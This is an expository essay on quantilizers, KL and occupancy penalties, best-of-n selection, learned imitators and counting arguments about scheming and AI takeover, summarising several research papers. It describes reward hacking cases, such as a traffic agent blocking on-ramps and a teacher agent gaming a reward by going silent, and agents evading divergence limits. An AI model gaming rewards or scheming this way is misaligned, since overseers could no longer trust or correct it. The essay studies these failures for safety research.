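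A designer who draws actions from a record of real human behaviour still has to decide which people to include, what they know and what situation they are in, much as the designer of a uniform draw has to decide on a list. If the record covers only the network's own staff, a takeover might appear once in a million sessions. If it covers everyone who has ever typed commands into the network, including intruders, a takeover might appear once in a thousand, which would make the odds of danger about a thousand times higher.

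Difficult goals cause a bigger problem. To succeed reliably, a quantilizer needs a *q* no larger than the probability that a draw from γ succeeds. Suppose people take control of the network once in a million attempts. If one attempt in ten achieves the goal, *q* can be 0.1 and the probability of a takeover is at most 1 in 100,000. If one attempt in a billion achieves it, the bound is 1,000, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The danger then depends on what the rare successes look like. For a goal nobody has achieved, such as whole-brain emulation, the record doesn't show whether the first success would be safe.

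Carey made a similar point in the 2019 post *When to use quantilization*, where one condition for using a quantilizer is that doing better than a human by some small factor is enough. Carey also argues that in fully general, autonomous tasks, an action's consequences can spread so far that its hidden effects have no useful limit in either direction. Only imitation then has a guarantee, and it could produce an AI that thinks like a person but faster.

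### Single moves or whole plans

A base distribution can describe single moves or whole plans, and the bound covers only what the distribution describes. In an example from Taylor, an agent plays two games, and in each it names a number between 0 and 1 and gets that amount of utility. The base distribution γ is uniform. Suppose harm occurs only when both numbers exceed 0.875, which has probability 1/64 under γ. An agent that quantilizes each game separately with *q* = 1/8 always names two such numbers, so it does harm 64 times as often as γ. An agent that quantilizes over pairs of numbers, also with *q* = 1/8, draws from the pairs that add up to at least 1.5. It does harm one time in eight, or 8 times as often as γ.

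Quantilizing each of *n* moves separately can multiply the expected harm by (1/*q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. In another of Taylor's examples, an AI buys or sells one share every minute, and another computer records these choices as 0s and 1s. After a million minutes, that computer runs the record as a program. Either choice has probability 1/2 under γ, so each trade looks ordinary, but the resulting program could launch a dangerous AI. Quantilizing over the whole series prevents this, but then the base distribution has to cover series of a million trades.

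Developers face a similar choice when they train a language model with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn high rewards more probable. They usually start from a base model and penalize the trained model for departing from it. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

KL(π‖β) = sum of π(*x*) log(π(*x*)/β(*x*))

where π is the trained policy and β is the base policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each situation, possibly at random.

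A quantilizer's KL divergence from its base distribution is at most log(1/*q*), because no ratio Q(*a*)/γ(*a*) exceeds 1/*q*. Other policies within the same limit on KL divergence can have much larger ratios, because the divergence is an average of the log ratios. For example, under a limit of 10 nats, a policy can take an action 10 per cent of the time even if the base takes it only once in 10<sup>40</sup> attempts, since the divergence can be as low as about 8.9 nats. A quantilizer with log(1/*q*) = 10 can make the same action at most about 22,000 times as probable, so it would take it less than once in 10<sup>35</sup> attempts.

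The 2025 forum post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* connects these penalties with the Outcome Pump. Its author thinks that extremely unexpected solutions were common in the game-playing systems of the 2010s but are uncommon in language models, and suspects that limits on how far training can change a policy are part of the reason. The author concedes that limits on actions are not quite the right kind, because the important quantity is the change in the distribution over outcomes. A commenter replied that the penalty mostly keeps individual sentences natural, and that a model can still write long, beautiful paragraphs that lead to blatant cheating.

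Training may keep a policy near its base even without a penalty. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2026) found that, of the many solutions to a new task, reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs tends towards the one with the smallest KL divergence from the base model. This could make the base model a better guide to what a trained model will do, but we still wouldn't know how much a small change in actions can change the results.

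Suppose a quantity, such as a patient's blood sugar, goes up or down by one unit at each of 1,000 steps. The base policy makes the two directions equally likely, and a new policy goes up with probability 0.55. The divergence between them is only 0.005 nats per step. But the quantity ends at least 100 units above its starting value in about half of runs under the new policy, and in fewer than one in 1,000 under the base policy.

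### Penalizing actions or visited states

The alternative is to compare the two policies' occupancy measures, meaning how often each policy visits each state, or takes each action in each state. If no state is more than 1/*q* times as frequent under the new policy as under the base, any harm that adds up over states is at most 1/*q* times as large as under the base. The proof is the same as for actions, but the bound also covers harm from many slightly unusual moves.

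*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) compares the two kinds of penalty in five environments. Each environment has a true reward and a proxy, an imperfect substitute that the agent trains on. The proxy correlates with the true reward in the situations a reasonable base policy visits. In a traffic simulator, for example, the proxy is the average speed of all vehicles and the true reward depends on commuting time. An agent trained on speed alone learned to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while the cars on the ramps waited forever.

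The table gives the median true reward over five training runs with penalties based on the χ² divergence, a stricter measure than KL. Higher numbers are better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic control | Blood glucose | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| None (base policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
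| Proxy, penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| Proxy, penalty on states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 |
| Proxy, penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

The penalty on actions prevented the worst results everywhere, but it did not improve on the base policy for pandemic control or blood glucose. Penalizing visited states and actions together improved on the base policy in all four environments. In the glucose simulator, a policy that acted almost like the base policy but gave slightly less insulin to save money produced glucose levels far outside the healthy range. The fifth environment was a chatbot, where the two penalties are the same because each response counts as a single action. The χ² penalty reached 16.94 there, compared with 16.81 for KL and 16.37 for the base policy.

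Each figure is for the penalty strength that worked best, judged by the true reward. A designer who could measure the true reward wouldn't need a proxy, so the results in practice would probably be worse. Penalizing states alone also worked less well than penalizing actions in the traffic simulator.

Laidlaw and colleagues also proved a guarantee, which follows from a short calculation. Rescale the proxy *p* and the true reward *t* so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, and let *r* be their correlation. Then *p* = *rt* + √(1 − *r*²)*n*, where *n* is the part of the proxy unrelated to the true reward, also with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average of *n* under a new policy can't exceed √χ², where χ² is the average, under the base, of the squared difference between 1 and the ratio of the two policies' frequencies. So

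average of *t* ≥ (average of *p* − √((1 − *r*²)χ²)) / *r*

For a quantilizer making a single choice, χ² is at most 1/*q* − 1. Suppose the correlation is 0.9 and the proxy is normally distributed under the base. The top 10 per cent of actions average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, and the square-root term subtracts 1.31, so the true reward is guaranteed to improve by about half a standard deviation. The top 1 per cent average 2.67, but the square-root term subtracts 4.34, so no improvement is guaranteed. A quantilizer can therefore lose its guarantee by selecting too sharply, even when the proxy is good.

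### Later tests of staying close to a base

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds directly on this definition of a proxy, but other recent results are less favourable. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested penalties on visited states, using ten training runs in each of several small gridworlds. In many cases, no penalty strength made a real improvement score better than both a safe starting policy and a policy that exploits the proxy.

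An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the safe policy has a proxy return of 0, the improved policy 10 and the exploiting policy 20, and the improved policy is at distance 1 from the safe one. A penalty above 10 per unit of distance makes the improved policy score worse than the safe one. If the exploiting policy is at distance 1.5, only a penalty above 20 makes it score worse than the improved policy, so no penalty works. If it is at distance 3, any penalty between 5 and 10 works. The base therefore has to be closer to the improved policy than to the exploiting one, by a wide enough margin.

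Staying close to the base also fails if the base already makes the harmful output fairly probable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through an example with a finite set of outputs and a base whose true reward is 0.3085. With one proxy, a method that could depart from the base only up to a fixed limit got a proxy reward of 0.870 but a true reward of about 0.042.

A common alternative to training is best-of-*n* selection, which draws *n* outputs from the base and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. It has the same guarantee as a quantilizer with *q* = 1/*n*, because an output's chance of being among *n* draws is at most *n* times its base probability. Taylor's optimality result implies that the quantilizer's expected score is at least as high as that of best-of-*n*. If scores are uniform between 0 and 1 and *n* is 10, the quantilizer averages 0.95 and best-of-10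 averages 0.91.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) analyses a threshold beyond which a larger *n* lowers the true reward, and a softer version of best-of-*n* selection that spreads probability over several high-scoring candidates. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applied the softer version to robot policies, with 75 candidates per choice. Without selection, the policy safely completed 43.8 per cent of its tasks, and the better settings added about 8 to 9 percentage points. Very soft selection lost most of the gain because it ignored useful information in the scores. No setting was best for both safe completions and safety violations under every type of scoring error.

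One can also build caution into the reward instead of the base distribution. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), policies trained on an ordinary proxy did much better with a KL penalty than without one. After fine-tuning made the reward model pessimistic, the policy trained without a penalty did better. A pessimistic reward model removes the need for a base distribution in training, but only if it is pessimistic about everything the policy can find.

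### Learned imitators

Nobody knows the probability of every human action, so in practice the base distribution is a model trained to imitate people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this substitution can undo the protection. Training penalizes an imitator heavily for giving too little probability to what people do, but hardly at all for giving a little probability to something they never do. If people never take over the network and the imitator gives a takeover a probability of 1 per cent, KL(people‖imitator) is only 0.01 nats. A policy that copies the imitator exactly then has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from people.

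The problem is worst in new situations. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave, gives shorter hypotheses more initial weight, and updates on the evidence. For any hypothesis that fits the data and any simple event E that has never happened, there is a rival hypothesis that people will behave in the same way until E happens and then pursue some utility function as effectively as possible. The rival is Δ bits longer because it must also describe E, the utility function and the search for a good policy. Both hypotheses have made the same predictions so far, so the rival keeps at least 2<sup>−Δ</sup> of the other's weight.

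A reinforcement learning agent can therefore wait for E and then pursue its reward almost optimally, while diverging from the imitator by about Δ bits in total. This divergence doesn't depend on how carefully the real people behaved or on how long the agent acts afterwards. More data rules out old events as triggers, but the complexity of the simplest event that has yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The imitator's probabilities come from human frequencies in familiar situations but largely from the lengths of descriptions in new ones, where they again depend on the language.

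In the experiment, Mixtral, an openly available language model, served as the base policy and also played a student. The agent played a teacher and earned a reward after each student reply, based on how positive the reply sounded. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5 out of 1. Each conversation was limited to 256 tokens (pieces of text), and the agent could diverge from the base model by at most 10 or 20 nats in total.

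With a limit of 20 nats, the agent used much of it at the start to switch to saying nothing. The student then said nothing either, and continuing the silence used very little more. The agent also switched to single spacing to fit in more rewards. With 10 nats, it only partly succeeded in keeping both sides silent. A limit of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student. They infer that the agent was further from the real people than from the model of them.

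GPT-3.5 compared pairs of conversations and chose the base model's teacher over the 20-nat agent 88.7 per cent of the time, and over the 10-nat agent 84.7 per cent. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 20-nat agent was silent more often. Behaviour can therefore change permanently even when the average divergence per token is small, and Cohen and colleagues recommend that developers monitor the total divergence.

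The experiment supports the step that matters most for a base distribution, which is that an agent can easily push an imitator into simple behaviour that people rarely show. It didn't test the claim that nearly optimal policies have short descriptions, because the silent policy was simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward. Silence is also not catastrophic, and the theorem concerns an ideal imitator that no computer can run.

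Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator that gives each action the lowest probability it has under any credible hypothesis. Suppose the chance of a takeover is 0, 0.1 and 1 per cent under three credible hypotheses, and the chance of an ordinary delivery is 99, 97 and 95 per cent. The imitator gives the takeover 0 and the delivery 95 per cent, and it uses the remaining probability to ask a person for help. As long as the true description of human behaviour is among the credible hypotheses, no action is more probable under the imitator than under real people. A limit on divergence from the imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from real people.

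The drawback is that the agent sometimes has to stop and ask. An earlier theorem shows that the cubes of its probabilities of asking add up to a finite number over all time, so it asks less and less often. However, nobody knows a practical way to compute this imitator. Several ordinary models could stand in for the set of credible hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover every relevant possibility.

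## Whether the danger persists under most measures

Symmetry, description length and the frequencies of a real process all left the designer with a choice. That choice would hardly matter if nearly every reasonable measure led to the same conclusion. People usually make this claim about the goals of advanced AI systems. In the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024), one reader granted that an argument from the number of goals needs a measure, but held that most goals conflict with human values under every measure anyone can sensibly define. For a random satisficer, the corresponding claim is that dangerous plans outweigh safe ones under nearly every measure on its acceptable plans.

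### Counting the measures

In May 2026 a writer on the forum LessWrong used Bertrand's paradox to criticize arguments that count goals. A typical argument is that only a tiny fraction of possible goals are compatible with human survival, so a superintelligent AI will probably have goals that are not. The writer compared a list of goals to a map projection. On a Mercator map, Greenland looks almost as large as Africa, although Africa is about 14 times as large. A list of goals may similarly distort the proportions of the different minds that training produces.

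A reader replied that this only moves the problem up a level, because almost no probability measure over possible minds gives a large share to minds that value human happiness unless somebody has built a lot of specific information into it. The writer answered that this was another counting argument, over measures instead of minds, and open to the same objection.

The writer is right, and the ten-move game shows how much the objection matters. The game has 17 acceptable outcomes, of which 16 are takeovers of the delivery network and one is the ordinary delivery. We can pick a measure on these outcomes at random by breaking a stick of length 1 at 16 random points and using the 17 pieces as weights. If the first piece is the weight of the ordinary delivery, that outcome has a probability above one half only when all 16 points fall in the second half of the stick. The chance of this is 1 in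 65,536, so a takeover is more likely than not under nearly every measure.

A random measure on the 528 acceptable sequences can be picked in the same way, by breaking the stick at 527 points. If the first 16 pieces belong to the sequences that take control, they cover more than half the stick only when at most 15 of the 527 points fall in the first half. The chance of that is less than one in 10<sup>100</sup>, so an ordinary delivery is more probable than a takeover under nearly every measure. The claim that nearly every measure makes a takeover probable therefore holds for outcomes but not for sequences, even though the agent and the game are the same. The reader's proviso about specific information doesn't help, because both lists are short to describe and can be written down without knowing which plans are dangerous.

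The share of measures that make danger more probable than safety also depends on which measures are counted. For plans that spend between 1 and 1,000,000 units, drawing the *k*-th power of the amount uniformly makes danger more probable when *k* is above about 0.29. This is true of 35 per cent of the values of *k* between −1 and 1, but 90 per cent of the values between 0 and 3. Averaging over measures therefore requires a further choice of measure, a regress that Shackel met when averaging over ways to draw a chord.

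The writer also offered an analogy. Only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one with legs. Yet legs are common among such animals, because evolution doesn't draw DNA sequences uniformly. The writer argued that nobody knows how hard it is to set up a selection process that makes sparing humanity as common among AI systems as legs are among these animals. The reader agreed that the main task is to find out how training changes the distribution. As an illustration, the reader guessed that the chance of a friendly superintelligence was one in 10<sup>9,999</sup> for a network with random parameters, about 20 per cent for one built on a pretrained model, and perhaps 50 per cent after further training.

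The analogy is weaker for a random satisficer, which does draw its plan at random. Once the designer has fixed the measure, counting by that measure gives the correct probability, and no later selection process changes it. The analogy applies again if training produces the measure, as when the agent draws from a learned imitator of human behaviour.

### When a verdict is robust

One can avoid having to count measures by making a claim about every measure within a stated distance of a reference measure. Let *o* be the odds of danger under the reference, and suppose that the density of every other measure in this range, relative to the reference, varies by at most a factor of R. By the earlier bound, the odds of danger under all of these measures lie between *o*/R and *o*R. The probability of danger is therefore at least 99 per cent under all of them if *o* is at least 99R, and at most 1 per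 cent if *o* is at most 1/(99R).

If the reference odds of danger are a billion to one and R is a million, danger has a probability of at least 99.9 per cent under every measure that R allows. If the odds are 1 to 32, as in the ten-move game, the probability can be anywhere from 0.003 per cent to 97 per cent when R is only 1,000. A robust verdict therefore needs both extreme odds under one measure and a limit on how far reasonable measures differ from it. For Bensinger's random plans, the extreme odds would correspond to a gap in description length, and the limit to the length of the translators.

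Some claims about goals would probably pass this test. In the 2026 exchange, the reader imagined drawing an idealized agent's goal at random from all valid descriptions, weighted by length, and would have bet at 999,999 to 1 that the agent would not want to build anime cat-girls. The writer doubted that there was a single privileged way to encode goals but accepted the general point. If switching encodings changes a goal's probability by at most a factor of 10,000, a one-in-a-million chance rises to no more than one in a hundred. The claim that friendly goals are rare is harder to assess, because it depends on the total weight of all the goals that would leave people unharmed.

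### Functions and parameter settings

Neural networks are the best-tested case of choosing at random among acceptable options. A network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, determine which function it computes. Here a network is acceptable if it gives the right answer on every training example. The counterpart of a dangerous plan is a network that overfits, meaning it fits the training examples but does badly on new cases.

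Belrose and Pope use overfitting to attack an argument about schemers, AI systems that behave well in training only so that they can pursue other goals later. According to that argument, training will probably produce a schemer, because a very wide range of goals would lead a system to scheme and only a few specific goals would make it behave well without scheming. Belrose and Pope apply the same reasoning to a network that learned to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers and 19,999 possible sums, which gives 19,999<sup>100,000,000</sup> possible functions. The training set had 992 problems, so 19,999<sup>99,999,008</sup> of these functions answer all of them correctly. A function drawn uniformly from that set would get only about 5,000 of the nearly 100 million other problems right, but the trained network did generalize to new problems.

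The bad functions can also be found. Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for doing poorly on new images and found parameter settings with near-perfect accuracy on the training set but less than 53 per cent on new images, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Ordinary training reached 98.5 per cent, often with parameters quite close to the bad ones.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference. They reject it along with nearly all arguments for scheming, and put the probability that future AI systems will start to scheme spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, instead blamed the way the options were listed. Suppose the training data lie on a straight line. Hubinger argued that a great many programs compute the line, since one can take the simplest one and keep adding comments or other idle bits. It is therefore a mistake to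 count only one way to learn the line against countless ways to memorize the points and do something arbitrary elsewhere. A simple function leaves more bits idle, so it has more versions, and a count of parameter settings favours it.

A critic asked how anyone could count parameter settings when so little is known about them. Hubinger proposed using the most realistic measure that one can reason about, such as one that favours small circuits or fast programs. The argument then again depends mainly on the choice of measure. Steven Byrnes, another researcher, added that counting and simplicity are roughly equivalent under any sensible measure on strings of bits.

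Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, explain when this equivalence holds. For example, a language might have the four descriptions 0, 10, 110 and 111, each written in a string of three bits. Any bits left over after the description are idle.

| Description | Three-bit strings that begin with it | Uniform over the strings | Uniform over the descriptions |
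|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000, 001, 010, 011 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 10 | 100, 101 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 110 | 110 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 111 | 111 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

Drawing strings uniformly gives a description of ℓ bits the weight 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, which is the same as weighting by length. Without idle bits, short descriptions lose their advantage. If 110 and 111 stand for functions that overfit, the probability of overfitting is 1/4 with idle bits and 1/2 without them. Buzaglo and colleagues stress that their results depend heavily on the choice of parameterization.

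### Networks drawn at random

Whether real networks have enough idle parameters is an empirical question. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) studied it in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* with a method called guess and check, which draws all the parameters uniformly at random until the network classifies every training example correctly. This is a random satisficer whose plans are parameter settings. With very small training sets, the resulting networks did about as well on new cases as those trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method, which adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce error. Chiang and colleagues concluded that no special bias of SGD is needed to explain why networks generalize.

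Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison with 2,000 networks from each method, fitted to 16 examples of handwritten 0s and 7s. When SGD started from weights between −1 and 1, as in the earlier experiment, it averaged 83.6 per cent on new digits and guess and check averaged 82.8 per cent. With standard starting values, SGD reached 96.3 per cent, while guess and check hardly changed. Weights as large as those in the earlier experiment produce extreme outputs, so the measured error is almost zero as soon as the network fits the examples, and SGD then changes the network very little.

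Peleg and Hein also started SGD from random networks that already fitted the examples, and it improved nearly all of them. They infer that networks that generalize as well as SGD's make up only a small part of the volume of fitting networks. But guess and check takes so much more computation as examples are added that they had to stop at 32 examples.

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) estimates what guess and check would find with up to 600 examples from ten classes, where actually running it would take too much computation. The networks had 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. The estimates come from the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics that takes a random walk through the weight settings. Each time it reaches a combination of training and test accuracy, it makes further visits to that combination less likely. Once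 it has visited all the combinations about equally often, the accumulated penalties show how many weight settings produce each combination.

The table gives the results for the smallest network. For random weights, it shows the most common test accuracy among the weight settings that fit the training data.

| Training examples | Digits, random weights | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, random weights | Clothing, gradient descent |
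|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

A function drawn uniformly from those that fit the examples would get 10 per cent on new images, whatever the size of the training set. Random weights do far better, and the advantage of gradient descent shrinks as the data grow, though not perfectly regularly. For a deeper network on the digits, the gap fell from 25.7 points to 8.3 and then rose to 12.6. Gradient descent still did better in every comparison at 600 examples. Pakman and colleagues think the trend reconciles Peleg and Hein's results with an experiment on larger training sets, in which typical random networks often generalized at least as well as those trained by SGD.

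### Why random weights generalize

Buzaglo and colleagues proved that uniformly random weights favour functions that a small network can compute. Suppose a small network, the teacher, labels every input correctly, and a wider network, the student, has the same number of layers. Each weight can take one of a fixed number of values, including zero. The student computes the teacher's function if some of its hidden units copy the teacher's and all its other hidden units have outgoing weights of zero. The incoming weights of those other units can then take any of the allowed values.

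Take two-layer networks with 100 inputs, a teacher with 10 hidden units, a student with 1,000, and four possible values per weight. Copying the teacher fixes 100 × 10 + 1,000 = 2,000 of the student's 101,000 weights, so a random student does it with a probability of at least 4<sup>−2,000</sup>. That is tiny, but bad networks face worse odds as the data grow. A network that is wrong on more than 10 per cent of inputs fits *n* random examples with a probability below 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>. Among the networks that fit, the expected odds of drawing such a bad one are therefore at most

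0.9<sup>*n*</sup> × 4<sup>2,000</sup>

which falls below one in a hundred at about 26,400 examples. A bound that counts all the student's weight settings and ignores the idle ones would require about 1.3 million. This is a simplified version of the proof, but it shows why the number of examples depends mostly on the size of the teacher.

If the weights are continuous, a student copies the teacher exactly with probability zero, because thousands of weights would each have to take a specific value. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, solved this by showing that settings close to a copy compute nearly the same function and still take up enough volume. In their bound, the error on new cases shrinks in proportion to the number of examples and grows with the width and depth of both networks. The random network also generalizes when a few of the training labels are wrong, even though it has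 to reproduce the wrong ones. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) reports a test of related theory on 1,000 networks drawn by guess and check. The experiment avoided SGD because SGD may favour some fitting networks over others.

The advantage of random weights depends on the kind of network. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that, for a simple matrix factorization model, guess and check generalizes worse as the model gets wider and better as it gets deeper. The generalization of Peleg and Hein's random networks hardly changed with width and got worse with depth.

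Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measured the volume around trained networks. They estimate that weights drawn at random from the starting distribution of Pythia 31M, a small language model, have about a one in 10<sup>360,000,000</sup> chance of behaving almost exactly like the trained model. Overfitted networks took up less volume than networks that generalized, as the theory would suggest. Under a uniform measure on all real numbers, some of these volumes are infinite, because the weights attached to pixels that never appear in the data can take any value, so they also used the distribution from which developers draw starting weights, which has a finite total.

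### From networks to plans

Counting functions instead of parameter settings is the same choice as counting outcomes instead of action sequences. The network case shows that a verdict can depend on the measure even when it seems too extreme for the measure to matter. In the addition example, the functions that overfit outnumber the good ones by hundreds of millions of orders of magnitude, but the prediction of overfitting was still wrong because the two measures also differ by an enormous factor. In terms of the bound, both *o* and R were astronomically large.

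The philosopher Michael Huemer has suggested applying the principle of indifference only to the variable that explains the others. A network's parameters explain its function, so this rule would put the uniform measure on the parameters. In the ten-move game, the moves explain the outcome, so the rule would favour drawing from sequences of moves, which gives a 3 per cent chance of a takeover. But the moves themselves come from the random numbers in the agent's program, which could be written to turn those numbers into moves in many ways. For a random satisficer, the result of the rule therefore still depends on the programmer's choice. Belrose and Pope don't accept Huemer's principle.

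Another difference matters more for safety. Each training example has a chance of exposing a network that would do badly on new cases, which is where the factor 0.9<sup>*n*</sup> comes from. But dangerous plans pass the satisficer's threshold however many times the agent applies it, so the chance of picking one stays equal to their share of the measure among acceptable plans.

Byrnes makes a similar point about schemers. A capable system with almost any goal could give the right answers in training in order to pursue that goal later, so the examples don't rule the goal out. On this view, we can learn little about scheming from the evidence about overfitting. Another commenter pointed to an agent trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right instead. Placing the coin elsewhere in a couple of per cent of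 the training episodes fixed the problem. Byrnes answered that such scheming is far beyond these simple agents. The two positions are compatible if training helps only when the intended and unintended goals would lead to different behaviour on the training examples.

A designer could give the satisficer checks that dangerous plans sometimes fail. If each check catches a dangerous plan one time in ten, independently of the others, and never rejects a safe one, 44 checks divide the odds of danger by about 100. But adding checks does not remove a kind of danger that none of them can detect.

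The gap between SGD and random weights shows that training does not draw parameters uniformly, which weakens arguments that use counting to predict what trained systems will be like. Alexander Turner has similarly objected that training selects agents that make plans rather than the plans themselves. One reply is that the facts that make dangerous plans succeed also influence which agents do well in training. Turner's objection doesn't apply to a random satisficer, because it draws plans by definition.

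### A set of measures

A designer may not know the agent's measure, for example because the agent takes the first acceptable plan that a complicated search program finds. The designer could then consider a set of measures and work out the range of probabilities they give to choosing a dangerous plan. If the set contains every measure, and at least one acceptable plan is safe and at least one is dangerous, the range runs from 0 to 100 per cent.

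Such a range does not reflect the benefit of safety work. The last column of the table shows the probability of a takeover after a filter removes 15 of the 16 sequences that take control in the ten-move game.

| Set of measures | With all 16 control sequences | With one left |
|---|---|---|
| Every measure | 0–100% | 0–100% |
| Densities within a factor of 10 of uniform over sequences | 0.3–24% | 0.02–1.9% |
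| 90% uniform over sequences, 10% any measure | 2.7–12.7% | 0.2–10.2% |
| Any mixture of uniform over sequences and uniform over outcomes | 3–94% | 0.2–50% |

Every row except the first starts from one or two particular measures, so the designer has to justify those measures and the allowed distance from them. How much the filter helps also depends on the set. In the third row the worst case barely improves, because a tenth of the weight can still go to the one dangerous sequence that remains.

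The writer in the 2026 exchange preferred something like a range of probabilities to a single probability that superintelligence will kill everyone. The reader asked whether the writer would accept a bet that pays a billion dollars if that doesn't happen and costs one cent if it does. Accepting shows only that the writer gives survival a probability of more than about one in 100 billion, which nearly any set of measures allows. The writer was unwilling to bet near even odds but increasingly willing at odds further from even, as someone with a range of probabilities would be. Someone who considered every measure and judged each bet by the least favorable one would refuse even the billion-dollar bet.

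### Choosing by explicit criteria

Jobst Heitzig and colleagues, who design agents that aim for a target instead of maximizing, propose replacing the random draw with explicit safety criteria for choosing among the plans that meet the agent's goal, such as how much power, resources or control each plan gives it at each step. Turner had claimed that no clever scheme based on expected utility avoids the tendency to seek power. Heitzig and colleagues replied that they saw no proof of this, and that the reasoning seemed to assume a uniform random choice. The power-seeking theorems also cover maximizers, but they don't cover a rule that uses a fixed safety score, because its choices don't depend only on expected utilities.

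An agent that chooses by a single criterion only has to rank the plans, which requires much less than a measure. A change of coordinate doesn't affect which plan uses the least of a resource. In the resource example, an agent that picks that plan uses one unit whichever coordinate its designer chooses.

With two criteria, the scale matters again. Suppose one plan spends 10 units and disturbs 40 people, while another spends 60 units and disturbs 5. If the agent adds the two numbers, the first plan looks safer (50 against 65). If it adds their base-10 logarithms, the second looks safer (about 2.5 against 2.6).

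One measure of power that Heitzig's group considers is the number of reachable states, which again depends on what counts as a separate state. In the ten-move game, an agent that has just taken control can still reach 16 outcomes, while an agent that has made an ordinary delivery can reach only one. The criterion correctly ranks the delivery higher. But if a log records every move, both agents can reach 16 different final states after six moves, and the criterion ranks them equally. If the list of states distinguishes hundreds of harmless ways to idle after a delivery, the criterion ranks the takeover higher.

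Empowerment, another of their candidates, measures how much information an agent's actions can convey to its future surroundings. In a deterministic world, it is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach, so it is 4 bits after the takeover and 0 after the delivery. Relabeling the states one for one doesn't change it, so it avoids the problem with coordinates, but it still depends on which states the designer treats as different.

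Exact counts often take too much computation, so the group has considered approximating them with the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. This requires a distance between states, so the designer must decide, for instance, how many routers have to differ between two states to put them as far apart as one injured person would.

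An agent that picks the plan with the best safety score is also optimizing, and it will find plans that score as safer than they are. If the score counts only what the original agent can still do, sending out Armstrong's cream-cheese subagent may score as well as pressing the button and stopping. The designer could instead use the score only to discard the worst plans and let the agent draw one of the rest at random. The measure used for the draw then affects the risk again, but only through the dangerous plans that were not discarded.
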